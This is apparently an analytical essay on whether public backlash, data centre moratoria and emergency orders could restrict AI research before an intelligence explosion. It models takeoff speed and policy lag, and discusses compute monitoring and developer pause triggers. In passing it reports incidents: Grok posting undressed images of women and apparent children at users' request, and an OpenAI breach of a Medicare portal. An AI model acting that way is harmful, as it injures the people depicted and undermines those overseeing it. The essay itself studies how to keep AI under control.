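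The anger was mostly about living next to a data centre. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these grounds for years. The ballot in Piqua did not distinguish voters who objected to noise from any who wanted to stop an intelligence explosion, but nothing suggests that many voters had the second motive.

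### New York's moratorium

New York was the first state to pause large data centres statewide. The legislature passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul took no position on the bill at first, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and she did not sign it. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, which a member of her staff described as the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

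| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | In force since 14 July | Passed, but awaiting the governor's decision |
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What it pauses | Environmental permits that the state may grant or refuse | New permits for large data centres |
| When the pause ends | When the state finishes an environmental review, with no fixed date | After one year |
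| Main exceptions | Applications complete by 14 July, and purely local permits | Projects already under construction |

Fifty megawatts is about what 40,000 American homes use on average. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), both measures exempt sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including the state's own Empire AI consortium. A commercial developer could hardly claim the research exemption for a giant data centre, but the exemption suggests that legislators were not trying to restrict research.

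Hochul expects the review to take about a year. But the order sets no deadline, so the pause could last longer (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). On 2 December, supporters of the stricter bill rallied to urge her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

Hochul signed the moratorium order two days before Hugging Face announced the attack, the summer's most alarming AI incident, so the moratorium was not a response to it. Her reasons were local. She said that "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

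### Do these pauses stop computing or move it?

Limits on data centres mostly move or delay construction. By May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, more than a third of what the state draws on a hot summer day. Developers never build everything they request, but the state's moratorium has put $10 billion of projects on hold, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The 130 or more data centres already in the state keep running. Developers can also avoid the moratorium by staying just under 50 megawatts or by building in a state that wants the tax revenue.

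Other pauses are even smaller. Memphis rejected an 18-month moratorium in a tied vote, then adopted one of 135 days. Boise's council approved a ban on "mega data centers" a week after the midterms, although nobody had applied to build one there. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county with a pause, but governors were hesitant to follow New York.

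Having to move does delay developers. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so a developer that loses a site late in the process may lose a year or more of computing power. If most states adopted moratoria at once, companies would have to build abroad or do without, and the growth in computing would slow. Even then, a developer short of chips could ration its customers before its researchers, since the researchers are working on the next product, and research would suffer only if the shortage became severe.

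The opponents' demands also look easy to settle. New York's order directs regulators to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, and directs another agency to help towns negotiate benefits such as infrastructure and local hiring. If developers paid, many objectors would get what they asked for, much as the test ban treaty satisfied people who were worried about strontium in milk.

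### Undressing apps and police cameras

The clearest recent ban on a use of AI comes from Europe. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation of X.

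The Commission had proposed changes to the EU's AI Act two months earlier, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft contained no ban on such tools, but negotiators added one. The amendment came into force on 27 July, and the ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. The policy lag was about eleven months, which is quick for a law that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most of 27 governments. It was quick because a suitable bill was already going through the legislature, as with the American drug law of 1938.

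The Digital Omnibus banned the use of AI that had outraged people, but it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products. xAI could continue training better versions of Grok as long as it prevented them from digitally undressing people.

Facial recognition is an older example, and it shows how such bans can weaken. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019. Many more cities followed in 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. At the same time, the public learned that Detroit police had arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because software had wrongly matched his driving licence to a shoplifter's picture. Boston banned city use, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses. Amazon stopped selling its facial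 recognition software to police.

Then violent crime rose, and police asked to use facial recognition again. New Orleans had banned it in December 2020 and let officers use it again for serious crimes in 2022. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021 and reversed the decision a year later. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, where bans were still in place, had got around them by asking neighbouring forces to run searches. Companies kept improving the technology, which none of the city bans tried to prevent.

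### Why research is a harder target

Each of these restrictions had an advantage that a campaign against AI research would lack. The women in the Grok pictures and Robert Williams could describe on television what had happened to them. An intelligence explosion might one day harm anyone, so the campaign would have no particular victims to put forward. Neighbours of a data centre can attend a council meeting, and the council can refuse a permit under ordinary planning law. No council has similar authority over an experiment that runs on rented chips in four states, or any way of knowing about it. The rules were also easy to write, since anyone can measure megawatts or recognise an undressing app.

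The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depends on whether its benefits and costs are concentrated on a few people or spread among many. When a town blocks a data centre, the neighbours and the developer both have a lot at stake, so both organise, and the neighbours have more votes. A limit on AI research would make everyone slightly safer and cost a few very rich companies a fortune. The companies would have a strong reason to fight it, and most of the people who gained would barely notice. Wilson thought such rules sometimes pass, as the car safety laws of the 1960s did, when a skilled campaigner mobilises the public, often with the help of a scandal.

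### A majority in reserve

Wilson's exception leads to the most hopeful view of the polls for people who want a halt. In this view, politicians can ignore a broad majority while few people rank AI as a top issue, but a disaster that killed people would change the ranking overnight, and legislators of both parties would find that most of their voters already agreed. The data centre votes lend this some support. Hardly anyone named AI as a top issue, yet voters asked directly about data centres gave almost the same answer in every town.

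Large majorities can wait a very long time for the laws they want, though. Most Americans wanted a nuclear test ban six years before they got a partial one. For decades, more than 80% have favoured background checks on all gun buyers. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and four months later a modest bill to extend the checks still failed in the Senate. In 2022, within weeks of a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a narrower law that mainly tightened checks on buyers under 21. Strong public support can evidently lead to a much weaker law, even when the public knows exactly which rule it wants, as it did with guns.

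Public hostility to AI does not lead to limits on AI research. A ban on AI self-improvement would fit the two aims that AP-NORC found most popular, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but so would a kill switch and a retraining programme. Those are far easier to pass, and a government that adopted them could truthfully say it had responded.

Voters could bypass legislators in some places, as Italians did when they voted on nuclear power. The United States has no national referendum, but Californians can write and pass state laws themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A measure limiting automated AI research would be easy to explain after a disaster and would not need a deal in Washington. The companies could outspend its supporters, move the work to another state or ask Congress to override the result. California also holds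 these votes only at November elections in even-numbered years, unless the governor calls a special election. If a disaster happened in early 2027, the measure's supporters would normally have to keep the public angry until November 2028.

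## Could restrictions arrive before self-improvement has run its course?

Officials could use existing powers to restrict AI within days of a disaster, soon enough for almost any takeoff. A new law usually takes more than a year, which would be too late if the takeoff lasted only a year or two. Estimates of the takeoff's length run from months to decades, and a small change in one poorly measured number can move an estimate from one end of that range to the other.

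### Four delays

Policy lag, the time from an incident to a binding restriction taking effect, is the sum of four delays. People outside the company first have to learn that something has gone wrong (detection) and then that AI caused it (attribution). Next, a government has to decide what to do, and its measure has to take effect, which may happen long after the vote.

Any one of these delays can use up most of the available time. Australia's government learned of OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal about three months after it happened. The first 737 MAX crash made the news at once, but regulators grounded the plane only after a second crash more than four months later. The SAFE Act, a current American proposal, would start limiting the pace of research 18 months after becoming law.

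The lags below run from the event to the day the restriction took effect, or to the day it became law if its parts took effect at different times.

| Event | Restriction | Legal basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines door panel, 2024 | Grounding of 171 planes | Existing powers | 1 day |
| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | American grounding order | Existing powers | 3 days |
| Release of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Export controls on two models | Existing powers | 3 days |
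| Fukushima, 2011 | Shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors | Existing powers | Under a week |
| ChatGPT data leak, 2023 | Italian order to OpenAI | Existing powers | 11 days |
| Cruise robotaxi accident, 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Existing powers | 3 weeks |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Halt to deepwater drilling | Existing powers | 5 weeks |
| Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | Halt to one institute's trials | Existing powers | 4 months |
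| Blunders at federal laboratories, 2014 | Pause in gain-of-function funding | Existing powers | 4 months |
| Thalidomide reports in American newspapers, 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments | New law | 3 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | New law | 8 months |
| Grok's undressed images, 2026 | European ban on such tools | New law | 11 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | New law | 17 months |
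| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Aircraft certification act | New law | 21 months |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Community right-to-know act | New law | 22 months |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | New treaty | 9 years 7 months |

Five of the nine orders issued under existing powers came within two weeks, while the median new law or treaty took 17 months. But the fastest orders applied to particular aircraft, reactors or companies. The two orders that deliberately stopped research, after Gelsinger's death and the laboratory blunders, each took about four months, and one only withheld government funding. Even the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA came a year after scientists first voted to raise the alarm.

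The table also makes governments look faster than they are, because it leaves out disasters that led to no restriction, such as the Sandy Hook shooting.

### How long might a takeoff last?

The 17-month takeoff in the example by Chan and colleagues comes from an equation that economists use to describe innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

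The central estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI research, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a gap of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress about 1.31 (2^0.39) times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

The result is very sensitive to the gap. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.39, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years instead of 17 months. At 0.02 it would take about 25 years, and at zero it would never happen. The data are too poor to rule out any of these values. For example, the number of people publishing papers in a subfield stands in for research effort. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes the gap look larger than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, they mostly exclude improvements made after a model's initial training.

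Chan and colleagues also start from today's pace, although progress might jump as soon as AI can replace human researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

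In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and Tom Houlden modelled a software-driven explosion, allowing for such a jump and for a ceiling on how far software can improve. After trying many combinations of plausible values, they guessed that the explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

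Sceptics doubt that AI systems doing AI research could sustain their own progress. If the experiments needed to test new ideas must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues add that a self-sustaining loop may later stall, so an acceleration could be brief. In other industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

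The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform society, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff, because the companies that build AI are also the first to use it in their research and have strong reasons to do so quickly.

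Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow and broad abilities. AI might become much better at improving AI software without becoming much better at most other work. This kind of takeoff would be especially hard to stop through a backlash, because the public might see few signs of it.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, but the mix of tasks changed, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

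Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR spent 11 weeks trying to measure progress itself at Anthropic, and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the tests give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and tasks with clear answers may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

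*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, one of the abilities that human researchers were expected to keep longest. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results for eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. A separate, fixed AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. The model was then compared with the best of at least two human experts on each problem. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

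Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (range 1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

The final scores, however, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by AI models and found no truly new ideas in them, though they found none in the human experts' submissions either. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as often happens in real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or more.

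An older measure, the time horizon, suggests a similar speed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which means the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

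### Growth during the lag

If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of 3 months, as in TasteVal's recent trend, the ability would grow about 51-fold during the 17 months that the Oil Pollution Act took, and about 1.3-fold during a lag of one month, which was long enough for most of the emergency orders above.

This extrapolates a single measure far beyond anything Jaffe and Sherburn observed, based on less than a year of data on eight problems. A 51-fold gain would mean that the model could match a given result with one fifty-first of the computing time for its experiments, not that it was 51 times as intelligent.

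The choice of *d* matters as much as the choice of *L*. The next table uses TasteVal's low, central and high estimates for the recent trend, and the slower doubling time of the final scores.

| Doubling time | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 1.5-fold | 26-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 3.0 months | 1.3-fold | 6-fold | 51-fold |
| 5.0 months | 1.1-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold |
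| 14.6 months | 1.05-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

At the slowest doubling time, a legislature could take a year and a half to act and still regulate AI similar to what alarmed it, but at the fastest, that AI would have been superseded several times by then. An emergency order would work reasonably well at every doubling time in the table.

A constant *d* also ignores that doublings get shorter during an intelligence explosion, which is what makes one alarming. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so quality rises about 512-fold in 17 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would rise about 14-fold in that time.

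### How early would the incident have to come?

On the same figures, an incident before AI took over all the research would leave far more time for restrictions than one halfway through the takeoff. After *t* months, progress would be 18.75/(18.75 − *t*) times as fast as at the start. The shrinking doubling times add up to 18.75 months, when the formula gives infinite speed. Real progress would hit physical limits first, so the formula means little near that point. The table shows how fast progress would be on the day a restriction took effect.

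| When the incident happens | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before full automation | Takeoff has not begun | Takeoff has not begun | 1.4 times |
| At full automation | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 6 months after | 1.6 times | 3.9 times | Past the model's limit |
| 12 months after | 3.3 times | Past the model's limit | Past the model's limit |

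An incident a year earlier would help roughly as much as shortening the lag before restrictions by a year, but perhaps nobody can bring one forward. Incidents seem likely to come before full automation, since several happened in 2026. Using data from before the newest models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the self-improvement loop has about three-fifths of the strength it would need to sustain itself.

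TasteVal makes the remaining time look shorter. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out research taste. They say that adding their own trend for taste would make the loop self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI directed all the experiments and no research spending went to people. If a third of that spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only on the more favourable assumptions.

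Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a tool for forecasting when AI will far exceed human ability, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of research taste they did not test, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as quickly as the parts they did. If the forecast is right, the SAFE Act's limits on research, which could begin no earlier than the second half of 2028, would take effect at most a few months before superintelligence.

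### Making the lag shorter

Emergency powers like those in the SAFE Act would shorten the lag most, because officials could decide in days. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations must allow for such quick decisions, since progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. The June order against Anthropic, which left its rivals' models on sale, makes such abuse a realistic worry.

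An emergency power also needs a precise target. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies work out in advance how to pause specific research workloads. Unless governments also tracked the chips, officials could order a halt on the day of the disaster and then take months to find out whether anyone had complied. Monitoring computing power therefore shortens the time a restriction takes to have any effect, which may be much longer than the time it takes to become legally binding.

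Detection and attribution depend on incident reports. American state laws did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and Chan and colleagues judge that existing reporting rules either do not cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which measurements companies must report. They propose that companies report internal incidents and give regular figures on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve. An inspector already working at the company could begin investigating an incident the same day.

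Outside scrutiny can be slow even when the company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took nearly three months, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing the best methods could itself speed up a takeoff, but a government regulator would need to see the evidence even if the public could not.

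### Triggers agreed in advance

A developer can also commit to act when its models reach a set level of ability, without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this type in 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks that also track whether AI can automate AI research.

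In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some merit, and a national ban faces the same problem. But the change removed the part of the policy that would have worked fastest, leaving a system of thresholds and reports.

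A later review suggests how such thresholds work when a company hasn't promised to stop at them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. At the recent pace of improvement on TasteVal, models' ability to choose experiments would have more than doubled in that time.

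The disagreement shows that a trigger needs a measurement that different people will interpret the same way, and someone other than the company to interpret it. It does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, since the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A threshold based on the number of deaths is easy to judge but comes too late. One based on the pace of research could come early enough, but developers will argue about whether they have reached it.

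Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A binding rule on every leading developer would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country. It would also need a new law, so its supporters would have to accept a long legislative delay now to avoid one later.

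### A halt that comes too early

Restrictions can also arrive too soon. Suppose an accident in early 2027 led to a two-year moratorium, and takeoff would otherwise have begun in 2031. The moratorium would expire in 2029, two years before takeoff was due. If it had stopped all the relevant research, it might delay takeoff until 2033. The delay would probably be shorter, because chip factories and data centres could keep expanding during the halt, giving researchers far more computing power when they resumed. If the moratorium had covered only products, takeoff might begin on schedule.

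An early halt would also be hard to renew. Companies would point out that two years had passed without a catastrophe, and many people would conclude that the first alarm had been exaggerated. This halt would have to last four years, and both the moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding ended sooner than that. Legislators renewed the offshore drilling ban for much longer, but it had organised defenders.

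The delay would still give people time to build safeguards. But legislators under pressure usually set an end date because a temporary measure is easier to pass, and they rarely know how long the safeguards will take to build.

Lawmakers could instead make the restriction depend on what AI can do. A law might leave AI research alone until independent tests showed that AI was doing a set share of the work, then cap the pace until inspectors confirmed that certain safeguards worked. The rule would have no expiry date, so it could not lapse before the takeoff. Its supporters could pass it during the alarm after an early incident, long before it cost the companies anything.

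The weakness of a dormant rule is that officials might have to apply it when nobody is frightened. Tests might show in 2031, with no disaster in the news, that an AI system had crossed the threshold. By then AI companies would be richer, and the public anger over the 2027 accident that made the law possible would be gone. The regulator would still have to tell the country's most valuable companies to slow down.
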